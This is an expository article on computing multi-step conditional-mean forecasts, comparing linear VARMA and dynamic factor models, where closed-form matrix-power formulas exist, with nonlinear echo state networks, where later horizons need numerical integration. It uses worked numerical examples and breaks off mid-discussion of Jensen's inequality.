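# Multi-step forecasts of the conditional mean: nonlinear state-space models compared with linear VARMA and factor models

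## What is being forecast, and with which models

Multi-step forecasting means predicting a time series more than one period beyond the last observation. Economists routinely forecast gross domestic product (GDP) this way. GDP is a country's total output, and most statistical offices publish it once a quarter. The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), a poll of 32 forecasters, reported median predictions for annualised US GDP growth of 2.5% in the quarter then under way and 2.3%, 2.1%, 2.1% and 2.2% in the next four. Policymakers and businesses use the whole path to plan. A statistical model fitted to quarterly data usually supplies only the first of these numbers directly, because it is fitted to predict each quarter's growth from information available one quarter earlier.

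The difficulty of forecasting beyond the next quarter, to the second, third and fourth, depends on the model. In a linear model, the forecast is a weighted sum of past data, and a few matrix products are enough to compute the later quarters. In a nonlinear model, such as a recurrent neural network, the forecast for the next quarter is often just as simple to compute, but the later forecasts generally have no closed-form formula.

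### The conditional mean

Let T be the forecast date and h the horizon, the number of periods between T and the period to forecast. Write y(T+h) for the future value and I(T) for everything the forecaster knows at T. The conditional mean,

m = E[y(T+h) | I(T)],

is the expected future value given that knowledge. It is also the forecast with the smallest mean squared error. To see why, take any other forecast c, split its error into (y − m) + (m − c), and square:

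E[(y − c)² | I(T)] = E[(y − m)² | I(T)] + 2(m − c) E[y − m | I(T)] + (m − c)².

The middle term is zero because m is the mean of y given I(T). The other two terms are the variance of y around its conditional mean, which no forecast using the same information can reduce, and the squared distance between c and m. The total is smallest when c = m. The argument requires only a finite variance, so it holds for linear and nonlinear processes, for normal and skewed distributions, and at every horizon.

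Suppose growth next year will be 3% with probability 0.8 and −2% with probability 0.2. The conditional mean is 2%, which is not a possible outcome. Forecasting 2% gives an expected squared error of 4, compared with 5 for forecasting 3%, the likelier outcome. Under absolute error, the 3% forecast is better, with an average miss of 1 point compared with 1.6 for the 2% forecast. The best forecast under absolute error is the median, which here is 3%.

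The choice of target matters most when the distribution is skewed. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored several imaginary forecasters on them. A "statistician" knows the process and reports the true conditional mean, while a "pessimist" reports 0.05 every day. The statistician has a lower squared error than the pessimist, 5.07 against 7.61, but a slightly higher absolute error, 0.97 against 0.96. The asset's distribution has a long right tail, so its median is only 0.455 times its mean, and a forecaster who reports that median has an absolute error of 0.86. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) concludes that scoring reported means by absolute error is incoherent, since a forecaster who had known the scoring rule would have reported the median.

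The conditional mean is the right target when forecasts are judged by mean squared forecast error (MSFE), as they are in most comparisons of GDP forecasts. Econometricians mostly use squared error. In the two econometrics journals that Gneiting surveyed for 2008, 13 of the 14 papers that evaluated forecasts used it. Businesses use it less often. In a 2007 survey that Gneiting cites, 9% of respondents used squared error and 44% used absolute percentage error. For a company that loses money in proportion to the size of each forecast error, the median is the right forecast.

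### Three families of model in one notation

The conditional mean is the optimal forecast, but the function that maps present data to it is generally unknown, even one step ahead, and the forecaster has to estimate it (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2025, *From Many Models, One*). A model restricts the search to functions of a certain form. If the model is misspecified, meaning that no choice of its parameters can reproduce the process behind the data, its conditional mean is not the true one and is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

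The models in question all have a state-space form, in which a vector of numbers, the state, summarises the past. Ballarin, Dellaportas and colleagues (2022), in *Reservoir Computing for Macroeconomic Forecasting with Mixed Frequency Data*, write it with two equations. With inputs z(t), state x(t) and target y(t), and with an output equation that is linear in the state, they are

x(t) = F(x(t−1), z(t)),

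y(t+1) = W′x(t) + ε(t+1).

The first equation updates the state when new data arrive. The second maps the state to the next value of the target, using a matrix of weights W (the prime denotes its transpose) and a noise term ε that has mean zero and is independent of the state. The inputs may include the target's own past values. Both equations omit constants, which change nothing of substance.

A vector autoregressive moving-average (VARMA) model describes several series at once, each as a linear function of past values and past innovations of all of them. An innovation is the part of a new observation that the past gave no means of predicting. With one lag of each kind the model is

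y(t+1) = Φ y(t) + Θ ε(t) + ε(t+1),

where Φ and Θ are matrices of coefficients. A convenient state is the one-step forecast itself, x(t) = Φ y(t) + Θ ε(t). The latest innovation is the latest forecast error, ε(t) = y(t) − x(t−1), and substituting this gives

x(t) = (Φ + Θ) y(t) − Θ x(t−1).

This is the state equation above with z(t) = y(t), a linear F, and W equal to the identity matrix. For a single series with Φ = 0.5 and Θ = 0.3, if the earlier forecast was 1 and the outcome was 2, the new forecast is 0.8 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.3. Longer lags need a longer state vector, but F stays linear.

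VARMA models become unwieldy when there are many series. Even a plain autoregression with one lag has 900 coefficients for 30 series. A dynamic factor model avoids this by assuming that a few unobserved factors drive all of the series, each of which also has an error of its own. The New York Fed's *NYFed Staff Nowcast technical paper* sets out a model of this kind for estimating current GDP growth. In the present notation the factors are the state:

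x(t) = Φ x(t−1) + η(t),

z(t) = Λ x(t) + v(t).

The loadings Λ measure how strongly each observed series responds to each factor, η(t) holds the shocks to the factors, and v(t) holds the errors specific to each series. With two factors, the 30 series need 60 loadings and 4 autoregressive coefficients, plus the variances. *Nonlinear Dynamic Factor Analysis With a Transformer Network* (2026) uses a smaller version as its benchmark, with one factor behind production, sales, income and hours worked. If the target responds to the factors with loadings λ, then y(t+1) equals λ′Φ x(t) plus terms with mean zero, so the output weights are W′ = λ′Φ. The state equation differs from the common form only in that F takes the unobserved shock η(t) alongside the old state, whereas in the VARMA model it takes observed data.

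The echo state network is the nonlinear member of the group. It is a recurrent neural network, that is, one whose state at each date depends on its own previous state. Its update is

x(t) = α x(t−1) + (1 − α) tanh(A x(t−1) + C z(t) + ζ).

The only source of nonlinearity is the function tanh, which is applied to each element separately and maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The leak rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state carries over unchanged, so a value near 1 makes the state move slowly. The matrices A and C and the vector ζ contain random numbers, which the modeller draws once and rescales but never estimates.

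Estimation concerns only W. Running the data through the update produces the states x(1), x(2) and so on, after which a ridge regression of y(t+1) on x(t) finds the weights that minimise

Σ ‖y(t+1) − W′x(t)‖² + λ‖W‖².

Here λ is a penalty on large weights and is unrelated to the factor loadings above. The solution has a closed form, (X′X + λI)⁻¹X′Y, where the rows of X are the states, the rows of Y are the targets one period later and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is essential because the state often has many elements relative to the number of observations. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li use networks with 30 and 120 state variables for US GDP growth, where thirty years of data provide only 120 quarterly observations. In other fields the state may have thousands of elements. Ballarin and colleagues choose λ by holding back the last 50 observations, predicting them in ten blocks of five,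 and comparing one-step errors. Both the weights and the penalty are therefore tuned to predict the next quarter, and forecast errors at four quarters are not used in choosing either.

### Computed states and uncertain states

Taking the conditional mean of the output equation gives the forecast for the next period:

E[y(T+1) | I(T)] = W′ E[x(T) | I(T)].

The noise drops out, and the only remaining question is how much the forecaster knows about the present state.

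In an echo state network, the state x(T) can be computed from the data, because the update uses only the previous state, the observed inputs and parameters that the modeller drew at random. The one-step conditional mean is W′x(T), and the forecast replaces W with its ridge estimate.

The recursion needs a starting state, but the true one is unknown. The network therefore needs the echo state property, described in *Understanding the superiority of multi-model ensemble forecasts through reservoir computing* (2026), which means that under a common sequence of inputs, the state eventually stops depending on its starting value. Because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1, the distance between two runs with different starting points shrinks each period to at most α + (1 − α)‖A‖ of its previous size, where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A. With α = 0.5 and ‖A‖ = 0.8, that factor is 0.9, and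 at most 1.5% of the initial distance is left after 40 periods. The condition ‖A‖ < 1 is sufficient but not necessary, and Ballarin and colleagues scale A in a way that permits mild violations, citing several empirical studies in which these did no harm.

A VARMA state is computable in the same sense if the powers of Θ converge to zero, a condition econometricians call invertibility. Unlike the echo state, the VARMA state depends on estimated coefficients.

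In a factor model the data never reveal the state exactly. Each series mixes the factors with its own error, and the forecaster has to infer x(T) from the mixture. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which carries forward an estimate a(t) of the state and corrects it whenever data arrive:

a(t) = Φ a(t−1) + K [z(t) − ΛΦ a(t−1)].

The term in brackets is the surprise in the new data, and the gain K sets how far the estimate moves in response to it. K is larger when the series are less noisy. If the errors are normal, a(T) equals E[x(T) | I(T)], so the one-step forecast is W′a(T). *A dynamic factor model approach to incorporate Big Data* (2019) notes that without normality the filter still gives the best estimate among those linear in the data. It also notes that the filter's usual standard errors understate the uncertainty because they treat the estimated parameters as the true ones.

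That uncertainty does not vanish over time. According to *Mean Square Errors of factors extracted using principal components, linear projections* (2026), the filter's mean squared error quickly settles at a constant level. However, *Hidden Factor estimation in Dynamic Generalized Factor Analysis Models* (2022) proves that the error in estimating the present factors tends to zero as the number of series grows, while the error in predicting next period's factors does not. Averaging over many series cancels the errors specific to each, but present data do not contain future shocks, however many series there are. With a large panel, the present state of a factor model is therefore nearly known, and most of the difficulty is in predicting what happens next.

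The harder case is a stochastic nonlinear model, in which F is nonlinear and the state has unobserved shocks of its own. An example is a model with a factor whose persistence changes in recessions. The Kalman recursion no longer gives the conditional mean, because the mean of a nonlinear function of the state depends on the state's whole distribution, not just its mean. Even the one-step forecast then requires an approximation, commonly a particle filter, which represents the distribution by a large set of weighted random draws.

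Econometricians call models with a computable state observation-driven and models whose state has its own shocks parameter-driven. Knowing a model's class helps little in predicting how well it will forecast. In *Predicting Time-Varying Parameters with Parameter-Driven and Observation-Driven Models*, Koopman, Lucas and Scharth (2016) ran an extended simulation study and found that an important group of observation-driven models had predictive accuracy similar to that of parameter-driven models. Models in the same class can also be linear or nonlinear. The linear VARMA model and the nonlinear echo state network are both observation-driven, but only the VARMA model extends easily beyond one step.

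To forecast two steps ahead, the echo state network needs x(T+1) = F(x(T), z(T+1)), but the input z(T+1) has not been observed yet. Kock and Teräsvirta (2010) explain in *Forecasting with nonlinear time series models* that a nonlinear forecast follows directly from the model at h = 1 but usually requires numerical methods from h = 2 on. Forecasters have three methods for these longer horizons. An iterated forecast applies the one-step model h times, using each prediction as the input for the next step. A simulation forecast generates many random future paths from the model and averages their values at T+h. A direct forecast uses a separate model for each horizon, fitted to predict the value h periods ahead from present information alone.

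## Computing the forecast in linear models

None of these methods is necessary in a linear model, where the conditional mean has an exact formula at every horizon. Suppose the state follows

x(t+1) = Φ x(t) + η(t+1),

where η(t+1) is noise with an expected value of zero given everything known at t. All variables are deviations from their long-run means, so the equation needs no constant. Substituting the equation into itself gives the state two periods after the forecast date:

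x(T+2) = Φ[Φ x(T) + η(T+1)] + η(T+2) = Φ² x(T) + Φ η(T+1) + η(T+2).

After h substitutions it becomes

x(T+h) = Φʰ x(T) + Φʰ⁻¹ η(T+1) + … + Φ η(T+h−1) + η(T+h).

The next step is to take the expected value given I(T), and this is where linearity matters. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and a fixed matrix can move outside the expectation, so E[Φ η(T+1) | I(T)] = Φ E[η(T+1) | I(T)] = 0. The same holds for every other noise term, which leaves

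E[x(T+h) | I(T)] = Φʰ E[x(T) | I(T)].

The variance of the noise does not appear in the forecast because each noise term is only multiplied by a fixed matrix. Suppose a single series has a coefficient of 0.5, a present value of 2, and noise that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Next period's value is 2 or 0, the expected value one period later is 1 or 0, and these average 0.5, which equals 0.5² × 2. If the noise is +10 or −10 instead, next period's value is 11 or −9, the expected value one period later is 5.5 or −4.5, and the average is again 0.5.

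The variance does determine how large the forecast errors are. In the same example, the mean squared error two periods ahead is 1.25 with the small noise and 125 with the large noise.

### VARMA forecasts

The VARMA model fits this pattern. Its state is the one-step forecast, x(t) = Φ y(t) + Θ ε(t), and the next observation is y(t+1) = x(t) + ε(t+1). Putting the second equation into the first, one period later, gives

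x(t+1) = Φ x(t) + (Φ + Θ) ε(t+1).

The state therefore evolves through powers of Φ alone. Since y(T+h) is x(T+h−1) plus an innovation with mean zero, the forecast is

E[y(T+h) | I(T)] = Φʰ⁻¹ x(T) = Φʰ y(T) + Φʰ⁻¹ Θ ε(T).

*Counterfactual Forecasting for Panel Data* (2025) uses this closed form to forecast factors that follow a VARMA process.

With longer lags, it is easier to compute the forecasts one after another. The forecaster writes down the model equation for period T+h, replaces future observations with their forecasts and future innovations with zero, and keeps the past observations and innovations. Lütkepohl's *Vector Autoregressive Models* gives the recursion for a model without moving-average terms, which uses only past observations and earlier forecasts. In a model with q lagged innovations, the known innovations enter the equation directly up to horizon q. Beyond that, they affect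 the forecast only through the earlier forecasts.

As an example, take two series with

Φ = [0.5 0.2; 0.1 0.4], Θ = [0.3 0; 0 0.2],

where a semicolon separates the rows. The latest observations are y(T) = (2, 1) and the latest innovations are ε(T) = (0.5, −0.5). The one-step forecasts are

- series 1: 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.35,
- series 2: 0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.5.

For the second period the innovation is unknown, so the moving-average term disappears and Φ alone gives the forecasts, 0.5 × 1.35 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.775 for series 1 and 0.1 × 1.35 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.335 for series 2. Applying Φ again to these two numbers gives the forecasts for the third period. The table also shows the mean squared errors, assuming that the innovations have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other.

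| Horizon | Forecast, series 1 | Forecast, series 2 | Squared error, series 1 | Squared error, series 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.335 | 1.68 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.4545 | 0.2115 | 1.90 | 1.45 |

The forecasts move toward zero, the long-run mean, at a rate set by the eigenvalues of Φ, which are 0.6 and 0.3. At long horizons each forecast is about 0.6 times the previous one. Dropping the known innovations would lower the first forecast for series 1 from 1.35 to 1.2, but the third only from 0.4545 to 0.432.

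The squared errors come from another way of writing the model. A stable VARMA process is a weighted sum of all its past innovations, as *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains:

y(T+h) = ε(T+h) + Ψ₁ ε(T+h−1) + Ψ₂ ε(T+h−2) + …

Pollock, in *Lectures in the City 6*, splits this sum at the forecast date. The terms with innovations up to T form the forecast, and the later terms form the forecast error. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the innovations, the covariance of the h-step forecast error is Σ + Ψ₁ΣΨ₁′ + … + Ψₕ₋₁ΣΨₕ₋₁′. In the example, Ψ₁ = Φ + Θ has first row (0.8, 0.2), so the second period adds 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 to the squared error of series 1. Doubling Σ would double every squared error in the table but would not change the forecasts.

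Some models also include outside predictors, such as the oil price, whose future values are also unknown. The forecaster then needs a separate linear model for their expected values. The error covariance formula in SAS's *The VARMAX Procedure*, a software manual, includes a second sum for the errors in predicting these predictors.

The known innovations are past one-step forecast errors. The forecaster computes them in order, starting with a guess of zero for the first. In the example, less than 0.001% of the error in that guess remains after ten periods.

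Although these forecasts are easy to compute, economists more often use vector autoregressions (VARs), which have no moving-average terms. *Vector AutoRegressive Moving Average Models* (Düker, Matteson and colleagues, 2025) attributes this mainly to the difficulty of specifying and estimating VARMA models. Different pairs of Φ and Θ can describe the same process. For example, if series 1 is pure noise, its last value equals its last innovation, so no amount of data can show which of the two influences series 2. All equivalent pairs imply the same weights on past observations, so this ambiguity does not affect the forecast, but it makes the parameters hard to estimate unless the modeller imposes further restrictions. However, VARMA models can often describe the data with fewer parameters than a VAR, which is partly why *Forecasting with VARMA Models* (Lütkepohl, 2006) recommends them for linear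 forecasting.

### Factor model forecasts

In a dynamic factor model the forecaster does not observe the state, but the formula requires only its expected value. The calculation has three steps:

1. Run the Kalman filter through the data to obtain a(T), the estimate of the present factors.
2. Multiply by the transition matrix h times to obtain Φʰ a(T).
3. Multiply by the loadings of the target series, λ′Φʰ a(T).

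Suppose a model has one factor with a current estimate of 1.5 and a persistence of 0.8, and the target's loading on it is 0.6. Three periods ahead, the expected factor is 0.8³ × 1.5 = 0.768, and the forecast is 0.6 × 0.768 = 0.461. The filter's uncertainty about the current factor does not change this forecast. For example, if the factor is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the two forecasts are 0.369 and 0.553, which average 0.461.

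Stock and Watson (2016), in *Factor Models and Structural Vector Autoregressions in Macroeconomics*, also allow the error specific to each series to persist, so that error needs its own forecast. In the example, the factor contributes 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 to the target's current value. If that value is 1.3, the series-specific error is 0.4. With a persistence of 0.5, its expected value three periods ahead is 0.5³ × 0.4 = 0.05, which raises the forecast to 0.511.

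Stock and Watson also show how to handle factors with longer lags. If a factor depends on its last two values, f(t) = ψ₁ f(t−1) + ψ₂ f(t−2) + η(t), the modeller stacks the present and previous values into one vector. The transition matrix becomes [ψ₁ ψ₂; 1 0], whose second row moves the present value into the place of the previous one. Powers of this matrix then give the multi-step forecasts as before.

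With many series, forecasters can estimate the current factors more simply with principal components, which are weighted averages of the series, than with the Kalman filter. Stock and Watson cite a result by Bai and Ng that forecasters can treat these estimates as data when the number of series is large enough relative to the number of periods. A common compromise is to estimate the parameters using principal components and then run the Kalman filter with them, which also handles missing observations.

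For a single series, the Kalman filter for the factor model and the VARMA recursion give the same forecast once the filter has settled. Suppose a factor with persistence 0.8 drives a series that also has its own unpredictable error v(t). Subtracting 0.8 times the previous observation from the current one removes the factor's past and leaves λη(t) + v(t) − 0.8v(t−1). This remainder is correlated with its value one period earlier but not with earlier values, so the series follows an ARMA(1,1) model.

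### From monthly forecasts to a quarterly target

Many indicators in a factor model are monthly, while GDP is quarterly. The linear formula extends to this case because the expected value of a weighted sum of monthly values is the same weighted sum of their expected values, so the forecaster needs only the weights to turn monthly forecasts into a quarterly one.

For a variable measured at a point in time, such as the number of people employed at the end of the quarter, the forecast for the last month is enough. GDP is a flow, the total of three months' output. If the log of quarterly output moves approximately with the average of the three monthly logs, quarterly growth is the average of three differences: the third month of this quarter minus the third month of the last, and likewise for the second and first months. Writing each difference as a sum of monthly growth rates g gives

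quarterly growth ≈ (g₃ + 2g₂ + 3g₁ + 2g₀ + g₋₁)/3,

where g₁, g₂ and g₃ belong to the present quarter and g₀ and g₋₁ to the last two months of the previous one.

Suppose a forecaster at the end of March wants to forecast GDP growth for the second quarter. The monthly factor, with persistence 0.8, stands at 1.2 for February and 1.5 for March. Its expected values are 1.2 for April, 0.96 for May and 0.768 for June. The weighted sum is (0.768 + 1.92 + 3.6 + 3 + 1.2)/3 = 3.496, and with a loading of 0.6 the forecast is 2.10 percentage points above average growth. February and March, which precede the quarter, contribute 40% of this.

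The approximation is necessary because quarterly output is a sum of monthly levels, while the model describes growth rates. The log of a sum is not linear in the monthly logs, so the conditional mean of exact quarterly growth differs slightly from this figure. Stock and Watson point out that such approximations can also greatly enlarge the state, since it has to hold several months of each factor. Most modellers fix the weights in advance according to whether the variable is a stock or a flow. Ballarin and colleagues instead estimate them with a scheme in which a few parameters determine all the weights. Once those parameters are fixed, the forecast is still linear in the monthly data.

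An alternative is to add up the monthly data first and fit a quarterly model. Düker and colleagues note that the quarterly totals of a monthly VARMA process also follow a VARMA process, whereas those of a VAR generally do not follow a VAR. If the monthly model is correct and its parameters are known, adding up its monthly forecasts cannot give a larger mean squared error than forecasting from the quarterly model, because the monthly data contain all the information in the quarterly data. This may not hold when the models are estimated or misspecified.

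### Why iterated and direct forecasts agree

The recursion above produces an iterated forecast. *When are Direct Multi-step and Iterative Forecasts Identical?* (McElroy, 2015) proves that iterated and direct forecasts are the same if the forecaster has an infinite past of data and uses the same parameters for both. The result covers single linear series that are stationary, or become so after differencing, if they have short memory and their innovations can be recovered from the data.

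The proof rests on a property of nested expectations. The best forecast of y(T+2) made today is today's expectation of the forecast that will be made tomorrow:

E[y(T+2) | I(T)] = E[ E[y(T+2) | I(T+1)] | I(T) ].

In a linear model, the forecast of y(T+2) made at time T+1 is a weighted sum of data, and only y(T+1) is unknown at time T. Taking the expectation at time T replaces y(T+1) with its forecast, which is what iteration does. For a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.8, iteration gives 0.8 × 0.8 × y(T) = 0.64 y(T), and 0.64 is also the true coefficient in a regression of y(T+2) on y(T).

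In finite samples, the two sets of forecasts differ slightly for some models. McElroy's iteration uses the same weights at every step, so it drops the oldest observation each time it adds a forecast to the series. Recomputing the weights to use all the data removes the difference. For one model with a sample of three or four observations, McElroy found only minute differences. He also estimated a seasonal model on monthly retail sales of women's clothing for 1992–2001 and forecast the next 72 months. The two sets of forecasts differed by less than 0.0002 throughout, on a log scale where the series ranged from 7.5 to 8.5.

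Much larger differences appeared when McElroy changed how he fitted the parameters. Minimising one-step errors gave values of 0.389 and 0.445 for the model's two moving-average parameters, while minimising twelve-step errors gave 0.073 and 0.912. The second pair produced steadier forecasts, which were worse over this period, though he warns that a different test period could easily reverse the ranking.

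In large samples, both ways of fitting lead to the true parameters if the model is correct, but to different values if it is misspecified. Suppose the data follow y(t) = ε(t) + 0.5ε(t−1), but the forecaster fits a first-order autoregression. The correlation between neighbouring observations is 0.4, so the one-step coefficient is 0.4 and the iterated two-step forecast is 0.16 y(T). Observations two periods apart are uncorrelated, so a direct regression of y(t+2) on y(t) gives the correct coefficient, zero. The iterated forecast's mean squared error is 2.6% higher than the direct forecast's.

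McElroy calculated such losses for a range of misspecified models, assuming unlimited data. For monthly seasonal processes, parameters fitted to twelve-step errors forecast better at twelve steps than those fitted to one-step errors, though in most cases the gain was not dramatic. They did worse at one step, and for some models much worse. He concludes that one-step fitting is better when one set of parameters must serve several horizons. The calculations leave out sampling error in the parameters, which matters a great deal in short samples.

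### Uncorrelated innovations are not enough

These formulas give the conditional mean only if each future innovation has an expected value of zero given the past. Independent innovations satisfy this condition, and so do innovations whose variance changes predictably over time, as in many financial series, as long as their mean stays at zero.

The condition can fail when innovations are merely uncorrelated over time, because zero correlation rules out a linear relation between the past and the future but not a nonlinear one. Econometricians call a model strong if its innovations are independent and identically distributed, semi-strong if they have a conditional mean of zero, and weak if they are only uncorrelated. Dufour and Pelletier (2021) point out that the Wold decomposition, the general theorem behind linear time series models, guarantees only the weak form. It shows that a stationary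 series with no perfectly predictable part is a weighted sum of uncorrelated innovations.

In the weak case the recursion gives the best linear forecast. McCracken and McElroy (2014), in *Multi-Step Ahead Forecasting of Vector Time Series*, derive forecasts for several series at once. These forecasts have the smallest mean squared error among all linear functions of the data and, if the data are normally distributed, among all functions. Adding up monthly data can also turn a strong model into a weak one. According to Dufour and Pelletier, innovations that are independent in the original data are generally no longer independent after aggregation, although normally distributed innovations are an exception.

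Kock and Teräsvirta give an example in which the best linear forecast misses something predictable. Their series is bilinear, meaning that it contains a product of a past observation and a past innovation:

y(t) = γ y(t−2) ε(t−1) + ε(t),

with independent ε(t). It has mean zero and no correlation with its own past at any lag, so a linear model treats the whole series as innovations and forecasts zero. The conditional mean one step ahead is γ y(T−1) ε(T). With γ = 0.5, y(T−1) = 2 and ε(T) = 1.5, it equals 1.5. If ε(t) has variance 1, the mean squared error is 1 for the conditional mean and 1/(1 − γ²) = 1.33 for the linear forecast.

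At two steps the advantage disappears, because the product is then γ y(T) ε(T+1), which contains a future innovation and has an expected value of zero, the same as the linear forecast. Even at one step, the forecaster has to recover ε(T) from the data, and Kock and Teräsvirta note that checking whether this is possible usually requires numerical methods. They also report that bilinear models have had little success in economic forecasting. The example proves that a series without autocorrelation can be predictable, but it is weak evidence that nonlinear models can forecast GDP much better than linear ones.

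### Unknown parameters

The matrix-power formula also requires known parameters. In practice the forecaster estimates Φ and raises the estimate to the power h, which is a nonlinear operation even though the model is linear in the data.

Suppose the forecaster's uncertainty about an autoregressive coefficient a has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1. The two-step forecast requires the expected value of a², which is the squared mean plus the variance:

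E[a²] = 0.8² + 0.1² = 0.65.

Squaring the estimate gives 0.64 instead. The difference is small here, but it grows with the horizon. If a is normally distributed, the expected value of a⁴ is 0.448, compared with 0.8⁴ = 0.410. At eight steps the figures are 0.250 and 0.168. Most of the gap comes from coefficients near or above 1, which make the effect of today's value fade very slowly or not at all. In the factor example, the same uncertainty about the persistence would raise the three-step forecast from 0.461 to 0.482, if uncertainty about the persistence is unrelated to uncertainty about the factor and the loading.

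More data reduce the problem. The standard deviation of an estimated first-order coefficient near 0.8 is roughly 0.6 divided by the square root of the number of observations, so it is 0.1 with about 36 observations. With 144 observations, it falls to 0.05, and the expected square falls to 0.6425. Forecasters can account for the uncertainty by averaging the forecasts over many random draws of the parameters.

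The correction applies to a coefficient that is unknown but constant, because the same error then enters every step. Kock and Teräsvirta also describe a model whose coefficients take new, independent random values each period. In that model, the expected product of two successive coefficients is the product of their means, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the usual formula is exact. If the coefficients instead drift gradually, they become part of the state and multiply other parts of it. Stock and Watson note that this makes the state equation of a factor model nonlinear.

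## Why nonlinear dynamics block the same calculation

The linear formula works because next period's expected state depends only on this period's expected state. In a nonlinear model, it depends on the whole distribution of the state. A two-period-ahead forecast therefore has to average a nonlinear function over every value that next period's innovation might take.

In the echo state network, a forecast two periods ahead requires the state x(T+1) = F(x(T), z(T+1)), which depends on an input not yet observed. Ballarin and colleagues therefore add an equation that predicts the inputs from the state,

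z(t+1) = V′x(t) + u(t+1),

where V is a second matrix of output weights and u(t+1) is an innovation with mean zero, independent of the state. Substituting this into the update gives x(T+1) = G(x(T), u(T+1)), with G(x, u) = F(x, V′x + u). If q(u) is the probability density of the innovation, the two-step conditional mean is

E[y(T+2) | I(T)] = W′ ∫ G(x(T), u) q(u) du.

The innovation is inside the tanh, so the conditional mean depends on q. If G were linear, q would drop out, as in the previous section.

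### The multi-step integral

At three steps the relevant state is x(T+2) = G(G(x(T), u₁), u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the innovations of the next two periods. At horizon h, if the innovations are independent over time, the conditional mean is

E[y(T+h) | I(T)] = W′ ∫ … ∫ G(… G(G(x(T), u₁), u₂) …, uₕ₋₁) q(u₁) … q(uₕ₋₁) du₁ … duₕ₋₁.

The nearest innovation, u₁, passes through G a total of h − 1 times, and the last passes through once. Wu and Politis (2023), in *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models*, write the future value of a nonlinear autoregression in the same nested form, with the latest observations as the state.

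The number of variables to integrate over is the number of inputs times h − 1. A quarterly network with ten inputs requires 30 such variables for a forecast four quarters ahead. If the inputs are monthly, the state updates three times per quarter, and the same forecast requires 90.

Ballarin and colleagues start from a more general version, which separates the parts of the model:

E[y(T+h) | I(T)] = ∫ y g(y | x(T+h−1)) ∏ p(x(T+j) | x(T+j−1), z(T+j)) ν(z(T+j) | x(T+j−1)),

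where the product runs from j = 1 to h − 1 and the integral covers all future states, all future inputs and the target y.

The density g describes the target given the state one period earlier. Averaging y over g gives W′x(T+h−1), just as in the one-step forecast.

The density p describes the new state given the old state and the new input. In an echo state network, all the probability is on the value F(x(T+j−1), z(T+j)), so integrating over the states means substituting each update into the next.

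The remaining density, ν, describes the next inputs given the present state, and the network does not specify it. Regressing y(t+1) on x(t) requires only inputs the forecaster has already observed. For example, a network that predicts GDP from share prices does not forecast share prices.

Writing ν as a function of the state alone also assumes that the state captures everything in the past that helps predict the next inputs. Neither the random state weights nor the fitted output weights ensure this.

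The added input equation gives the mean of ν, which is V′x. That would be enough in a linear model, but in a nonlinear one the forecaster also needs the distribution of the innovations u, including any correlation between the innovations to different inputs. Ballarin and colleagues note that the expectation is intractable even if u is normal. They mention particle methods as one option, but set u to zero in their own forecasts.

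### A recurrent unit with exact values

A network with a single state variable makes it possible to compute these means and see where the formulas stop. Let

x(t+1) = S(2x(t) + e(t+1)),

y(t+1) = x(t) + noise,

where e is standard normal and S(v) = 2Φ(v) − 1. In this section Φ is the normal distribution function, so Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below v. Like tanh, S rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. The coefficient 2 combines the effects of the old state and of the predictable part of the input, and e is the unpredictable part. The present state is x(T) = 0.5.

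One step ahead, the conditional mean of y is the present state, 0.500. Two steps ahead it is the mean of x(T+1) = S(1 + e), which has an exact formula. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, give a short proof. Take a second standard normal variable Z, independent of e. Then Φ(1 + e) is the probability that Z is below 1 + e for a given e, and averaging over e gives

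E[Φ(1 + e)] = P(Z − e ≤ 1) = Φ(1/√2),

because Z − e is normal with mean zero and variance 2. The two-step forecast is therefore 2Φ(1/√2) − 1 = 0.5205. This number is also erf(0.5), where erf is the error function, a rescaled version of S with erf(v) = S(√2 v).

The same argument works from any starting state and gives E[x(t+1) | x(t)] = erf(x(t)). Three steps ahead, the forecaster can average over the later innovation with this formula, which leaves

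E[y(T+3) | I(T)] = E[erf(x(T+1))] = E[erf(S(1 + e))].

This last average has no such formula. The two-step proof relied on the variable inside S being normal, and x(T+1) is not normal. It lies between −1 and 1, with median 0.683 and mean 0.5205. Its density rises from −1 to 1 and grows without limit near 1. *Lecture notes* (2026) gives the mean of erf for a normal variable. Applying that formula as if x(T+1) were normal would give 0.460.

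Numerical integration gives the correct value, 0.475, by evaluating erf(S(1 + e)) at 21 equally spaced values of e from −5 to 5 and weighting each result by the normal density.

| Horizon | Conditional mean of y | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | The present state |
| 2 | 0.5205 | Exact formula, erf(0.5) |
| 3 | 0.475 | Numerical integration |

The forecast rises and then falls because feedback in the recurrent unit pushes moderate states away from zero, while accumulating uncertainty pulls the mean back toward it. A linear model with one state variable and a positive coefficient cannot produce this path, since its forecasts move toward the long-run mean at every step.

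The two-step mean has an exact formula only for some choices of S. Kuang and Lin derive exact means under normal inputs for several other functions common in neural networks, including the sine and max(0, v), but not for tanh. Tanh is a rescaled logistic function, tanh(v) = 2/(1 + exp(−2v)) − 1, and according to *Bayesian Perceptron* (2020), the mean of a logistic function of a normal variable has no closed form. Replacing S with tanh in the recurrent unit therefore requires numerical integration from the second step on. Numerical integration gives 0.550, while a common approximation that treats the logistic curve as a rescaled normal distribution function gives 0.554.

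### Jensen's inequality and the shape of the noise

Without noise, the state of the recurrent unit next period would be S(1) = 0.683, well above the true mean of 0.5205. Jensen's inequality explains gaps of this kind. If a function g is convex, meaning that it curves upward, the mean of g(v) is at least g of the mean:

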